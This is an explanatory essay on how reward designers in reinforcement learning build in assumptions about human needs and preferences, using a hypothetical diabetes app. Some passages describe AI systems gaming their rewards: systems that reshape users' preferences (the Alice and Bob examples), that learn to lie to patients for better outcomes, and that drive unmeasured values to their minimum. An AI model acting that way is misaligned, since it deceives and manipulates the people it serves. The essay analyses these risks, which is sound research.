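# Assumptions about human needs and preferences in reinforcement learning rewards, and how caution should rise with the stakes

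## What a reward function is and where the designer's assumptions enter

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, list Go, chess, data centre cooling and the fine-tuning of language models among its successes. After each action the program receives a number, the reward, and over many trials it changes its behaviour to collect more reward in total. The reward function is the rule that produces these numbers. It defines the task, because the program learns whatever behaviour earns a high total, whether or not anyone wanted it.

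The rule for a board game is easy to write, since a win can earn one point and anything else nothing. Outside games, a person or team, called the reward designer, has to decide what should earn points. If the system affects people, the designer must make assumptions about what those people need, want and would accept. Anyone whose interests the system affects is a stakeholder, including people who never use it. Reward design has had surprisingly little attention. In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2022) found that the field's standard textbook had four paragraphs on how to design a reward when no performance measure already exists. They then reviewed 19 publications on self-driving cars and found flaws in nearly all the reward functions.

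### States, actions and return

A hypothetical health app for people with diabetes illustrates the terms. Its first version only decides when to send a prompt to exercise. The state is the information the app has at a given moment, here the patient's recent step counts, the day of the week and the responses to earlier prompts. The actions are the app's options, such as sending a prompt in the morning, sending one in the afternoon or sending none. Each action leads to a new state and a reward. A policy is the system's rule for choosing an action in each state, and a trajectory is one complete sequence of states and actions, here perhaps a patient's first three months with the app.

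The rewards along a trajectory add up to its return. Since chance affects what happens, a learning algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected return, meaning the average over all the trajectories that the policy might produce:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r_{t+1}\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\tau$ a trajectory, $r_{t+1}$ the reward that follows the action at step $t$, and $T$ the last step. The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. With $\gamma=0.9$, three rewards of 1 in a row add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. According to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a small discount factor makes the system concentrate on immediate rewards, and a large one gives future rewards more weight.

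A real system resembles the app's first version quite closely. Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*, enrolled 13,463 Fitbit users in a 60-day randomised trial. For one group a learning algorithm picked each day's message from twelve options, six themes at two times of day. The reward was the relative change in steps over the 24 hours after the message:

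$$r=\frac{\text{steps in the next 24 hours}-\text{usual daily steps}}{\text{usual daily steps}}$$

After two months, this group walked about 210 more steps a day than people who got no messages. Its lead over people who got messages at random was no longer statistically significant.

### A ranking of outcomes and of gambles

A reward function matters for how its returns rank whole trajectories, and a single reward means little on its own. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) defines this ranking formally for a given reward function and discount factor: one trajectory ranks above another if its return is higher, and one probability distribution over trajectories ranks above another if its expected return is higher. Whoever writes a reward function therefore ranks both outcomes and gambles over outcomes.

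Designers tend not to notice what their rewards assume about gambles. Suppose a later version of the app sets insulin doses. The designer gives 1 point for a day of good blood sugar, 0 for an ordinary day on the old dose, and −20 for a day with a severe low, when the patient may pass out. These rewards put the outcomes in the right order, but the penalty for a severe low is too small. Suppose a new dose brings a good day 96 times in 100 and a severe low the other 4 times. Its expected return is 0.96 × 1 + 0.04 × (−20) = 0.16 a day, compared with 0 for the old dose, so a system that maximises return would switch to it and cause a severe low about every 25 days.

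Muslimani and colleagues show that multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the ranking unchanged, so the −20 has meaning only relative to the 1 and the 0. Adding a constant to every reward can change the ranking. Knox points out that this is harmless if all the trajectories available from a given state have the same length, but often they don't. For example, a bonus point for every day of use would add the most to the return from patients who never get well enough to stop using the app.

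The reward hypothesis is the claim that every human goal fits this form. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out what conditions a designer's preferences over distributions of histories must meet for a reward and a discount to reproduce them. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) notes that later work disputes the hypothesis under particular formalisations. One awkward case is a patient who refuses any dose that carries any chance of a coma, whatever the benefit. No finite penalty for a coma can reproduce that ranking, because the benefit will outweigh the expected penalty when the chance is small enough.

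Even where a matching reward exists, the designer rarely has it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) therefore models a system that has no access to the true reward function, which expresses the designer's preferences over outcomes, and that optimises a proxy reward instead. A reward function is misspecified if it ranks some outcomes differently from the people it should serve.

### Six points at which the designer assumes something about people

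A designer can misspecify a reward at six points: whose interests count, what is good for those people, which measurement represents that good, how one good is weighed against another, how much future effects matter, and what the reward leaves out.

For self-driving cars, Knox and colleagues say the people whose interests count include passengers, pedestrians, cyclists, nearby residents, manufacturers and regulators, and they expect the right weighting to differ between regions with different driving cultures. The health app mainly affects patients, but it also affects the relatives who deal with an emergency at night, the doctor who relies on the app's records and the insurer who pays. A reward that includes the insurer's costs but omits the relatives' sleep reflects a decision about whose interests count, even if the team never discussed it.

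The designer also makes an assumption about what is good for the people whose interests count. A designer who rewards a patient's steps, for example, puts walking more ahead of feeling well or living as she has chosen, though theories of well-being disagree about which of these is fundamental.

The system needs something it can measure. Shi and Knox (2026) observe in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* that an aim such as minimising a passenger's discomfort is not directly measurable. The designer therefore substitutes a proxy, a measurable quantity that should move with the real aim. Lee and colleagues describe their step-based reward as a proxy for physical activity, but it is a bad one for a patient who swims without her watch, because it doesn't count her swimming.

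Designers usually express trade-offs as weights. They multiply each measured quantity by a number and add up the results, so the ratio between two weights sets an exchange rate, such as how many hours of good blood sugar make up for one severe low. A formula with no visible weights can also contain exchange rates. The trial's reward divides extra steps by the user's usual daily count, so 500 extra steps are worth 0.2 for someone who usually walks 2,500 a day and 0.1 for someone who walks 5,000. Because the algorithm's objective is the total reward over all users, an extra step from the less active person counts twice as much. This assumes that the less active person's gains matter more, which may well be sound public health policy.

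The effects of discounting are easy to underestimate because it looks like a technical setting. Knox recommends calculating how many steps a reward takes to fade to a tenth of its value, which is $\log_\gamma 0.1$. For a self-driving system that acts ten times a second, as many do, $\gamma=0.99$ gives 22.9 seconds, and events a minute away have almost no influence. If the health app acts once a day, the same factor gives about 229 days, but diabetes damages eyes and kidneys over many years. Harm ten years away would have roughly $10^{-16}$ of the weight it would have today. Raising the factor to 0.999 increases that to about 2.6 per cent.

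The discount can also change which behaviour is best. In Knox's small example, an agent goes round one of two loops, choosing between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 one step later. The quick reward is better when $\gamma$ is below 0.5, and the larger one is better when it is above. Engineers often choose a lower discount factor because it makes learning more stable, so Knox separates the problem's discount from the algorithm's. For tasks with a natural end, he advises against discounting in the problem, partly because people do not value outcomes by exponential discounting. For tasks that go on indefinitely, he thinks it may be unavoidable. A cut-off goes further and ignores all later outcomes. In the Fitbit trial, a message that put someone off exercise the following week would not have lowered that day's reward, which covered 24 hours.

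### What the reward leaves out

An outcome that appears nowhere in the reward function has, in effect, a weight of zero. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the standard example of a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room and will probably knock over a vase in its path. The reward function gives the vase no value, though the designer never decided that it had none. Such omissions are common. Knox and colleagues checked ten reward functions for self-driving cars against a list of things that matter in driving, such as the passengers' experience and the effects on people outside the car, and judged that every one lacked at least one item. They call the exercise highly subjective, since nobody has settled what the full list should be.

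*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows why something given a weight of zero can fare much worse than if it were left to chance. In the paper's model, people care about several attributes of the world, limited resources force trade-offs among them, and the system's objective covers only some. The system can then trade any remaining amount of an unmentioned attribute for a little more of a mentioned one. If the process settles, every unmentioned attribute ends up at its minimum. One example is a content recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the designers optimise only the first two. Overall value rises for a while, levels off and then falls.

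Cross and colleagues report the objection that the model covers only proxies that omit something entirely, while a designer might use a crude measure that reflects everything a little. They study other kinds of error and reach a similarly bleak result. In a world with finitely many states, none of which people consider perfect, an agent whose values differ from people's in a single state can be catastrophic. Their example is a railway junction with four settings. The agent values three of them exactly as people do but gives the highest value to the fourth, in which two trains collide.

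Both results describe optimisation pushed to its limit, and most systems don't come close to that limit. An app that picks one of twelve messages cannot drive anything in a patient's life to its minimum. An omission from the reward that is tolerable in the app could be lethal in a system that controls an insulin pump, so a designer also has to consider how much harm the system could do if its reward is wrong.

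### What makes the stakes high

The stakes of an assumption are how bad it would be if the assumption were wrong, regardless of how likely that is. They vary with how the assumption is used, since the same belief about people can be trivial in one product and dangerous in another. Five things determine the stakes: severity, reach, reversibility, detectability and consent.

Severity is the harm to the person worst affected. The designers of an office heating controller and a hospital incubator controller might both assume that two degrees too cold does no damage. Office workers can put on a jumper, but a premature baby can die. Reach is the number of people exposed. If a program that ranks reading material for one school class wastes five minutes of each reader's day, that is a nuisance. The same error in a program that ranks posts for a hundred million users wastes more than eight million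 hours a day.

A harm is reversible if someone can undo it. Software that archives old files and software that erases them both assume the owner no longer needs those files, but if that assumption is wrong, the owner can get back only the archived ones. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a collection of small test environments, includes one where the agent has to push a box aside to reach its goal. The agent is rewarded only for reaching the goal, even if it carelessly pushes the box into a corner where it is permanently stuck.

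Detectability is how soon someone would notice a harm. If a lift controller neglects the top floor, the people waiting there complain the same morning. If a hiring filter rejects good applicants, the employer never sees their work, so it can't compare them with the people it hired. Reversibility helps only once someone has noticed the harm. Consent is whether those who bear the risk agreed to it. Pedestrians near a driverless taxi have not agreed to its risks, whereas a driver who switches on an experimental parking assistant has accepted some risk.

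A designer should want more evidence for an assumption if the possible harm is severe, widespread, hard to undo, slow to come to light or imposed on people who never agreed to the risk. These factors can change quickly within one product. Suppose the makers of the invented health app add medicine reminders to its exercise prompts, then add advice on insulin doses, and finally let the app set the doses through a pump. This range is realistic, as *Reinforcement learning as an innovative model-based approach*, a review of medical uses, covers both digital health and drug dosing.

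| What the app does | Assumption about the patient | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Times exercise prompts | More steps in the next day mean the patient is better off | A patient with a bad knee gets annoying advice, perhaps some pain, and mutes the app |
| Reminds patients to take medicine | A tap on "taken" means the patient swallowed the tablet | Patients tap to silence the alarm, missed doses go unseen, and a doctor may prescribe more than they need |
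| Advises on insulin doses | The patient will check the advice against her meal and how she feels | A tired or newly diagnosed patient follows a bad figure and her blood sugar drops dangerously |
| Sets insulin doses | The patient would accept the reward's balance between high blood sugar over years and a severe low tonight | The pump delivers a dose that nobody has reviewed, and a severe low during sleep can kill |

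Severity rises at every stage, but the other factors do not all rise with it. The false tap is probably the hardest failure to detect, since the tap is the only record. A severe low is obvious, though perhaps only when it is too late to reverse. The largest change comes between advice and control, when the patient's judgement is no longer a check on the app's errors. Each stage also needs its own consent. Participants in the Fitbit trial gave informed consent and could turn off the notifications at any time. Agreeing to automatic dosing is very different, and a patient who depends on a pump cannot simply switch it off, because going without insulin is also dangerous.

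## Deciding what should count: preferences, needs and interests

Before choosing what to measure, a reward designer has to decide what counts as doing well by the people the system affects. Suppose one user of the health app is Ruth, who has type 1 diabetes, so her body makes almost no insulin. When she signed up, she told the app she wanted to check her blood sugar every night, but most nights she dismisses the reminder and goes to sleep. If she understood her last kidney test, she might want tighter control of her blood sugar. She also needs insulin every day, whatever she thinks about it. The designer could serve what Ruth chooses, what she says she wants, what she would want if informed, or what she needs, and each would lead to a different reward.

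Most designers try to serve people's preferences, meaning how people rank outcomes through what they choose or say. According to IEAI (2026), an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, most widely used AI systems are built on the assumption that following people's preferences also means following their values. The assumption is convenient because a company can record clicks and answers far more easily than it can find out what is good for someone. Whether it is correct depends partly on what makes a life go well.

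### Three theories of welfare

Welfare, or well-being, is what is good for a person in itself and not just as a means to something else. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) use three leading theories of welfare that Derek Parfit set out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984): hedonism, desire satisfaction and objective lists.

Hedonists hold that only pleasure and pain matter. Jeremy Bentham proposed in 1789 to judge actions by how much of each they produce, and John Stuart Mill later added that some pleasures are better in kind than others. A hedonist designer would base the reward on how well Ruth feels and would care about kidney damage only because of the suffering it brings. Robert Nozick objected in 1974 by imagining a machine that could give people any experience they liked while they floated in a tank. Many would refuse to plug in, apparently because they want to do things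 and not just feel as if they had. An app that hid bad readings would be a small version of the machine, making Ruth feel better until the damage showed.

On a desire theory, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants, whether or not it is pleasant. This explains the refusals, and it suits economists and engineers because choices are easy to observe. In Parfit's counterexample, someone injects you with an addictive drug, and you then wake each morning with an intense desire for another dose, which you can always have. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful as long as you satisfy it promptly. If welfare were the sum of satisfied desires, the injection would have greatly improved your life. Parfit suggested counting only desires about one's life as a whole, and most people, considering their whole life, would want not to become addicts. A reward that adds up satisfied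 requests has the same problem as adding up satisfied desires, because a system can raise the total by creating requests.

Objective list theorists think that some things are good for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's examples include knowledge, developing one's abilities and mutual love. It is hard to say who decides what goes on the list, and how something can be good for a person who doesn't care about it at all.

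A designer can make progress without settling this dispute because the theories often agree. All three imply that a severe low during sleep is bad for Ruth. They disagree about whether the app should wake her for a mildly high reading, because waking her would spoil a night she was enjoying and go against her wish to sleep, but slightly protect her health.

### What people would want if they were informed

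Many desire theorists count only the desires a person would have after correcting her mistakes. The economist John Harsanyi, in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), distinguished the preferences people show from their true preferences, which are those they would have with all the relevant facts, careful reasoning and a calm state of mind. He also excluded antisocial preferences such as sadism and envy from any calculation of the common good. James Griffin, in *Well-Being* (1986), similarly tied welfare to desires based on a proper appreciation of what their objects are like. But when he asked what informed people would want, he arrived at a list that included accomplishment, understanding, enjoyment and deep personal relations, which brought his view fairly close to an objective list theory.

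Informed preferences handle simple ignorance well. If Ruth ignores her readings only because she wrongly thinks they are unreliable, serving her informed preference means serving what she already cares about. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, accept this as a partial solution where people change their minds because they learn something. But a designer cannot use it to decide whether earlier or later preferences should count when values change without new information, as when someone takes up religion or falls out of love with a career.

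Nobody can observe what Ruth would want if she understood everything, so the designer must guess, and designers tend to guess that informed people would agree with them. It would be better for the app to give Ruth the information and ask her again.

### Why needs are different from strong wants

A need is something a person must have to avoid serious harm. In *Claims of Need* (1985), the philosopher David Wiggins pointed out that needing something, unlike wanting it, depends on how the world is rather than on how someone thinks of the thing. If Ruth's blood sugar is falling fast, she needs sugar even if she feels fine and has never heard of hypoglycaemia. Wiggins's definition is roughly that a person needs something if she will suffer harm without it in every realistic and morally acceptable way the near future could go.

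Wiggins also distinguished needs by their gravity, their urgency, how far a change of circumstances could remove them, and whether something else would do instead. Ruth's need for insulin is grave and urgent, and nothing else will do. Her need for exercise is grave over a lifetime, but swimming would meet it just as well as walking. A designer who treats steps as the need is confusing the need with one way of meeting it.

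*Preference and Urgency* (T. M. Scanlon, 1975) gives the classic example of why a need should take priority over a strong want. A man would willingly go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. Although he wants the monument more than food, other people have much more reason to help him eat than to help him build. The strength of a preference shows how much something matters to the person who has it, but his claim on others also depends on what happens to him without it.

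In *Necessity and Desire* (1984), Harry Frankfurt used the name "principle of precedence" for the presumption that when one person needs something another only wants, the person who needs it comes first. He limited the principle to genuine needs. Someone who wants to run a marathon in costume may need a costume, but if he could easily drop the plan, that need gives him no stronger claim than wanting the costume would.

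The principle conflicts with the ordinary way of adding up rewards. Suppose turning off a night alarm is worth 0.03 points for each of 1,000 patients who sleep better, but causes one patient to go without a warning and have a severe low, which scores −20 points. The total is 1,000 × 0.03 − 20 = 10, so a system that maximises total reward would turn the alarm off. Frankfurt's presumption supports keeping it on, because a quiet night is a want for most of the thousand and avoiding a coma is a need. But the presumption cannot be absolute, or an app would have to wake every patient hourly to prevent one severe low in a century. Designers have to judge how large a risk to a need must be before it overrides ordinary wants.

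### Preferences adapted to deprivation

People who can't have something often stop wanting it. Jon Elster named his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable of the fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. He called such preferences adaptive and asked why a theory of justice should rely on satisfying wants that a lack of options has already shaped. He distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want what is available, as a Stoic might, because the fox doesn't notice his mind changing.

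Amartya Sen applied the point to poverty. He argued that a person with very little may learn to take pleasure in small mercies and to want only what seems possible, so a measure of satisfaction will hide the deprivation. One of his examples was a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but hardly any of the widows did, although widows in that society were especially deprived. Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), described malnourished women in a village in Andhra Pradesh with no reliable supply of clean water. They had not regarded their condition as wrong until they learned about alternatives from a government programme.

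A reward learned from these women's satisfaction would have put little value on clean water. The health app could make a similar mistake. A patient who has never been able to afford regular tests may say she doesn't care to know her blood sugar, and the app would then learn to stop offering her tests.

However, people can adapt to their circumstances without their preferences being distorted. People with long-term disabilities often rate their lives higher than outsiders expect, and a designer who dismisses those ratings as mere adaptation may be replacing good evidence with prejudice. A low expectation gives the designer a reason to check what options the person has had, but her preference may still be worth counting.

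### Choices that conflict with stated wishes

Ruth's wish to check her blood sugar and her habit of dismissing the reminder are both preferences, and they conflict. Economists usually trust choices more than words, because people may say what an interviewer wants to hear. Social media companies follow this approach on a huge scale when they rank posts mainly by engagement, the chance that a user will click, reply, share or linger.

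Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested whether users want what this ranking gives them. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets that the engagement algorithm would have shown each person, and the team collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. The comparison with recent tweets matters because people who follow angry accounts will see angry tweets under any ranking.

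The team measured effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely the answers vary. Tweets that the algorithm selected expressed more anger (0.47), more partisanship (0.24) and more hostility to the other political side (0.24), and they made readers feel worse about that side (0.17). Among political tweets alone, the increase in anger was 0.75. Users rated the algorithm's selection slightly higher overall, by 0.06, but rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm kept people on the site for longer. For politics, at least, the algorithm served users' behavior at the expense of their stated preferences.

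Ranking by stated wishes had a drawback too. Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by that person's survey answers. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it removed tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The pool of tweets was tiny, the participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and the audit looked at each timeline at only one moment. Even so, a designer who switches from clicks to survey answers should expect new problems as well as improvements.

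Newer evidence suggests that which behaviour we count matters as much as whether we count behaviour or words. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter), comparing each person's stated values, such as caring or tradition, with the values that posts expressed. On a scale from −1 to 1, the accounts people followed matched their values at 0.30, but the posts that the algorithm promoted matched at −0.15. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats, and a replication found a slight positive match for Republicans.

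Likes and reposts agreed with people's values fairly well. Replies agreed much less, probably because people often reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of the recorded engagement, but X's algorithm can give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If it treats an argument as a sign of interest, it will keep showing people more to argue about. The study is correlational and cannot prove that this loop causes the mismatch. For Ruth, the equivalent error would be to count every tap as approval when some of her taps only silence an alarm.

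### Preferences that the system changes

The system may also change what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example similar to the health app. Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order a burger. If its training rewards her future satisfaction, the assistant may learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, though her earlier self would have been horrified.

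To analyse such cases, the paper replaces the single reward function with a family of them, one for each state of mind $\theta$ that the person could be in. The system's actions can move the person from one state of mind to another. If each moment counts as the person sees it at that moment, the total over $H$ steps is

$$U=R_{\theta_0}(x_0)+R_{\theta_1}(x_1)+\cdots+R_{\theta_{H-1}}(x_{H-1})$$

where $\theta_t$ is the state of mind at step $t$ and $x_t$ is what happens at that step, meaning the situation, the system's action and the situation that follows. Recommender systems that learn from clicks roughly maximise this sum, since each click comes from the user as she is at the time.

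In the paper's numerical example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He hates the first showing and rates it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later showing +100. The running total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three, so any system that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases with two states of mind and a permanent change. If the changed person can be better satisfied on average than the original, a system that plans far enough ahead will always make the change, because the gain continues indefinitely and eventually outweighs the one-time loss.

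Instead, scoring everything by Bob's original preferences protects him if he starts out sceptical, but if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system will act to keep him one. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing whose evaluation counts and find a weakness in each.

| Preferences that score the outcome | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | The system gains by making people easier to please |
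| Those the person has at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Those the person had at the start | The system may hold people to views they would have outgrown |
| Those the person would have had without the system | The system cannot aim at improving people's preferences, and harmful influence is still possible |
| Those at each moment, with a ban on changing how preferences develop | Often the system may do nothing at all |
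| Those for the next step only | Clickbait still pays, and the system plans badly |
| One set that the designer picks as correct | The designer has to justify the pick |
| Every set the person could come to have, each of which must rate the system at least as good as inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

The mathematics cannot determine which of these rows to choose. As the paper points out, someone can keep Bob's numbers and change the story so that the influence seems welcome. If the story involved physiotherapy that a patient hates at first and later values, rather than conspiracy theories, most people would want the system to persist. The two cases differ in how the person changed and whether they had reason to accept it, which the rewards do not record.

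*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025) reports experiments in which participants chose YouTube videos from different recommendation systems. The recommendations changed what people watched and for how long, but barely changed their political attitudes. Participants in the main studies answered a follow-up survey after watching five videos, so the result is weak evidence about years of use or about especially susceptible people. A designer should not assume that every recommender reshapes its users, though an app that a patient uses every day for decades has far more opportunity to do so than five videos.

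### The case against deciding for people

Given these problems with preferences, a designer may want to reward meeting people's needs and ignore their wishes. The classic objection is that this is paternalism, interference with people for their own good. Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to force a competent adult to do anything, partly because people know their own circumstances and feelings better than others do. The designer, who knows only averages, doesn't know that Ruth works night shifts, that alarms frighten her grandson, or that she would rather risk some kidney damage than live by a timetable.

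The objection would stand even if the designer knew everything. Doctors may not treat a competent adult who refuses, even if her refusal is foolish, because the body and the life are hers. Saying that she would agree if she were rational doesn't justify overriding her. Isaiah Berlin warned in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) that once rulers claim to know what people's "real" selves want, they can ignore or coerce actual people and call it freedom. A designer who appeals to informed preferences can do the same by treating Ruth's objection as proof that she isn't informed yet.

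Software makes this worse because a reward function applies one judgement to every user, and most of them will never know that it exists, whereas a patient can argue with a bossy doctor or find another one. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) argues for AI that promotes human flourishing, but acknowledges that such a system could push people towards a narrow set of values and present this as kindness. The people defining the need may also profit from it; an insurer, for example, could easily persuade itself that patients need whatever lowers the cost of insuring them.

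One reply comes from Mill himself, who would let an officer pull a man back from an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because the man wants to cross the river and does not want to fall in. An app that blocks an insulin dose ten times the usual size, entered by a slip of the finger, also serves what the user wants. Another reply comes from Nussbaum. She thinks governments should secure people's capability to be well nourished without making them eat, so that a person with plenty of food can still choose to fast. A reward can likewise protect access to insulin, accurate information and emergency help without rewarding obedience.

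Overriding a person's preference is also not paternalistic when it protects someone else's needs. A self-driving car that keeps to the speed limit near a school, even when its passenger wants to go faster, protects the children, whose interests also count. Some defenders add that no design is neutral, since even a feed ranked by clicks shapes its users. They are right, but this only makes designers responsible for their influence and doesn't give them the right to steer people wherever they think best.

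I would be wrong to treat the objection as defeated.

A designer should be able to say that sincerely, because the replies cover slips, emergencies, access and harm to other people, but not an adult who understands the risk to herself and still refuses.

### What designers could aim at instead

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the idea that satisfying preferences is the goal. They dispute four assumptions: that people act roughly as if maximising a score, that rational agents should do so, that a system serves one person by satisfying her preferences, and that it serves many people by satisfying their combined preferences. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and that a ranking alone omits the reasons. Suppose Ruth prefers an evening walk to the gym because she walks with a friend. If the friend moves away, an app that recorded only the ranking will keep recommending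 the walk even though she no longer has a reason to take it.

They propose that designers start from the system's role and ask what standards suit it, with the people affected agreeing on those standards. A general assistant should meet the standard of a good assistant, which admits uncertainty about what the user wants, helps with hard choices without pretending to know the best answer, respects the values behind a request, and refuses to harm others. They note that companies already do something like this when they ask raters to judge whether a chatbot's answer is helpful or harmless, rather than to report what they would enjoy. They still accept ordinary rewards for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people willingly trade one aim against another.

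Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, also reject preference matching, but they worry that people with harmful values may endorse those values when they negotiate. They want AI to serve people's aspirations. The designer would reward competence, judged by results rather than approval, within fixed limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. A medical recommendation would score well if it improved health, even if the patient disliked it.

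They see a danger in their own proposal that they call the paternalism loophole. Exaggerated confidence in a treatment makes patients more likely to stick to it, so a system that learns only from results will learn to lie to people for their own good. They therefore make honesty a limit that no benefit can outweigh. Their proposal does less to settle what should count, because the user's goal determines which result matters, so Ruth would still have to decide how much comfort to give up for her kidneys.

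Laukkonen and colleagues argue that avoiding harm is not enough, just as curing mental illness does not by itself produce a good life. They want designers to aim at flourishing, which covers health, life satisfaction, meaning, character and close relationships. To avoid paternalism, they would let users authorise a system to hold them to their longer-term goals, but let nobody set those goals for them. Alice's request to refuse her junk food orders fits this well until she withdraws it. The designer then has to decide whether her earlier request or her withdrawal should count. Lang (2025), in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, considers the further objection that whoever controls an advisor built around a person's aspirations could use it to manipulate her. Lang replies that the design, if honoured, should rule out interference by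 third parties, but whether it is honoured depends on the company as much as on the design.

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) address the problem of changing preferences. They describe preferences in layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and personal identity to lasting values. Ruth's wish to sleep belongs to the first layer, and her wish to stay well for her grandson belongs to a deeper one. The system would pursue an estimate of her well-being, but only in ways that keep certain quantities below a set tolerance. One is how much her layers conflict over time. Another is how much she would regret the whole course of events, looking back from the end.

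This gives a designer something to monitor, but the second test has the same weakness as end-of-period preferences in the table, because a system that has changed Ruth enough will leave her with no regrets. Kanwal and Tran therefore also call for limits on manipulation, and their approach depends heavily on those limits. Someone must still choose the tolerances, and the mathematics does not determine which choice is correct.

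### What this means for the health app

If the app's reward is based on Ruth's choices, it will rise when she opens the app and fall when she dismisses a reminder. The app will learn not to send reminders at bedtime, which is fine for exercise but dangerous for insulin. If the reward is based on her stated wishes, the app will be rewarded for the nightly checks she asked for, and will need to ask again from time to time in case she has changed her mind. An app based on informed preferences would explain the kidney test in plain language before asking for her preference. One based on needs would put the most weight on avoiding severe lows and never running out of insulin.

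The newer proposals would change other parts of the design. Under the standard of a good assistant, the team would ask patients and clinicians what they expect from a good diabetes nurse, and would probably find that they don't expect nagging. Kazeev and Phan's limits would forbid the app to exaggerate a risk, even if doing so worked. Following Laukkonen and colleagues, the team would let Ruth choose whether the app should hold her to her goals. Following Kanwal and Tran, they would check whether patients care less about their health after a year of using the app, and if so, find out why.

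These answers suit different stages of the app. For exercise prompts, Ruth's choices are a reasonable guide, because a mistake does her little harm and she can mute the app. For medicine reminders, her stated wishes should count for more than her taps. Advice on doses should follow her informed preferences, so the app should show her the benefits and risks of a tighter target before she picks one. When the app controls the pump, no other part of the reward should override her need to avoid a severe low. Within that limit, she should still set the target, and if she understands the risk to her kidneys and still wants fewer alarms, the app should give her fewer.

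## Turning aims into measurable reward terms and weights

Once the team behind the health app has agreed on what should count for Ruth, it has to turn those aims into a formula that a computer can evaluate after every action. Shi and Knox set out a procedure that people without training in reinforcement learning could follow. The designer works out which aims matter for their own sake, finds something measurable for each, removes measurements that duplicate others, and fits weights by asking someone to compare outcomes. This produces a linear reward function, which is a weighted sum of the measurements.

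### Asking why each aim matters

A first list of aims usually mixes ends with means. To separate them, the procedure borrows from *Value-Focused Thinking* (1992), in which the decision analyst Ralph Keeney advised people to work out what they value before they look at the available options. The designer writes down every aim, asks why it matters, adds the answer to the list, and repeats this until only fundamental objectives remain. In Shi and Knox's driving example, avoiding traffic and roadworks are ways of saving time, and avoiding tolls and choosing fuel-efficient routes are ways of saving money. If the designer rewarded avoiding traffic instead of saving time, a car might take an empty road that adds an hour to the trip.

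The team's first list of aims for Ruth might be to log every dose, keep her readings in range and get her to open the app every day. Logging lets the app calculate how much insulin is still active, which it needs to work out a safe dose. Keeping readings in range prevents severe lows now and kidney damage later. If the only real reason for daily use is that the company sells subscriptions, that aim is the company's rather than Ruth's.

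### Finding something to measure

Some fundamental objectives are easy to measure, such as trip time in seconds and trip cost in dollars. For passenger discomfort, Shi and Knox suggest a satisfaction score, and for collisions, peak acceleration or jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes). The collision measure shows how easily a proxy can go wrong, since an emergency stop that prevents a crash also produces violent deceleration. If people could game a proxy, Shi and Knox advise using several at once, chosen so that scoring well on all of them requires roughly the behaviour the designer wanted.

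Several proxies can also count the same thing twice. Knox and colleagues describe a car whose reward penalises both collisions and repair costs, so damage to the car is counted twice. Dropping either penalty would leave something out, because collisions also hurt people and repairs also cover ordinary wear. They propose splitting the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, damage to other objects and damage to the car, then removing the last because repair costs already cover it.

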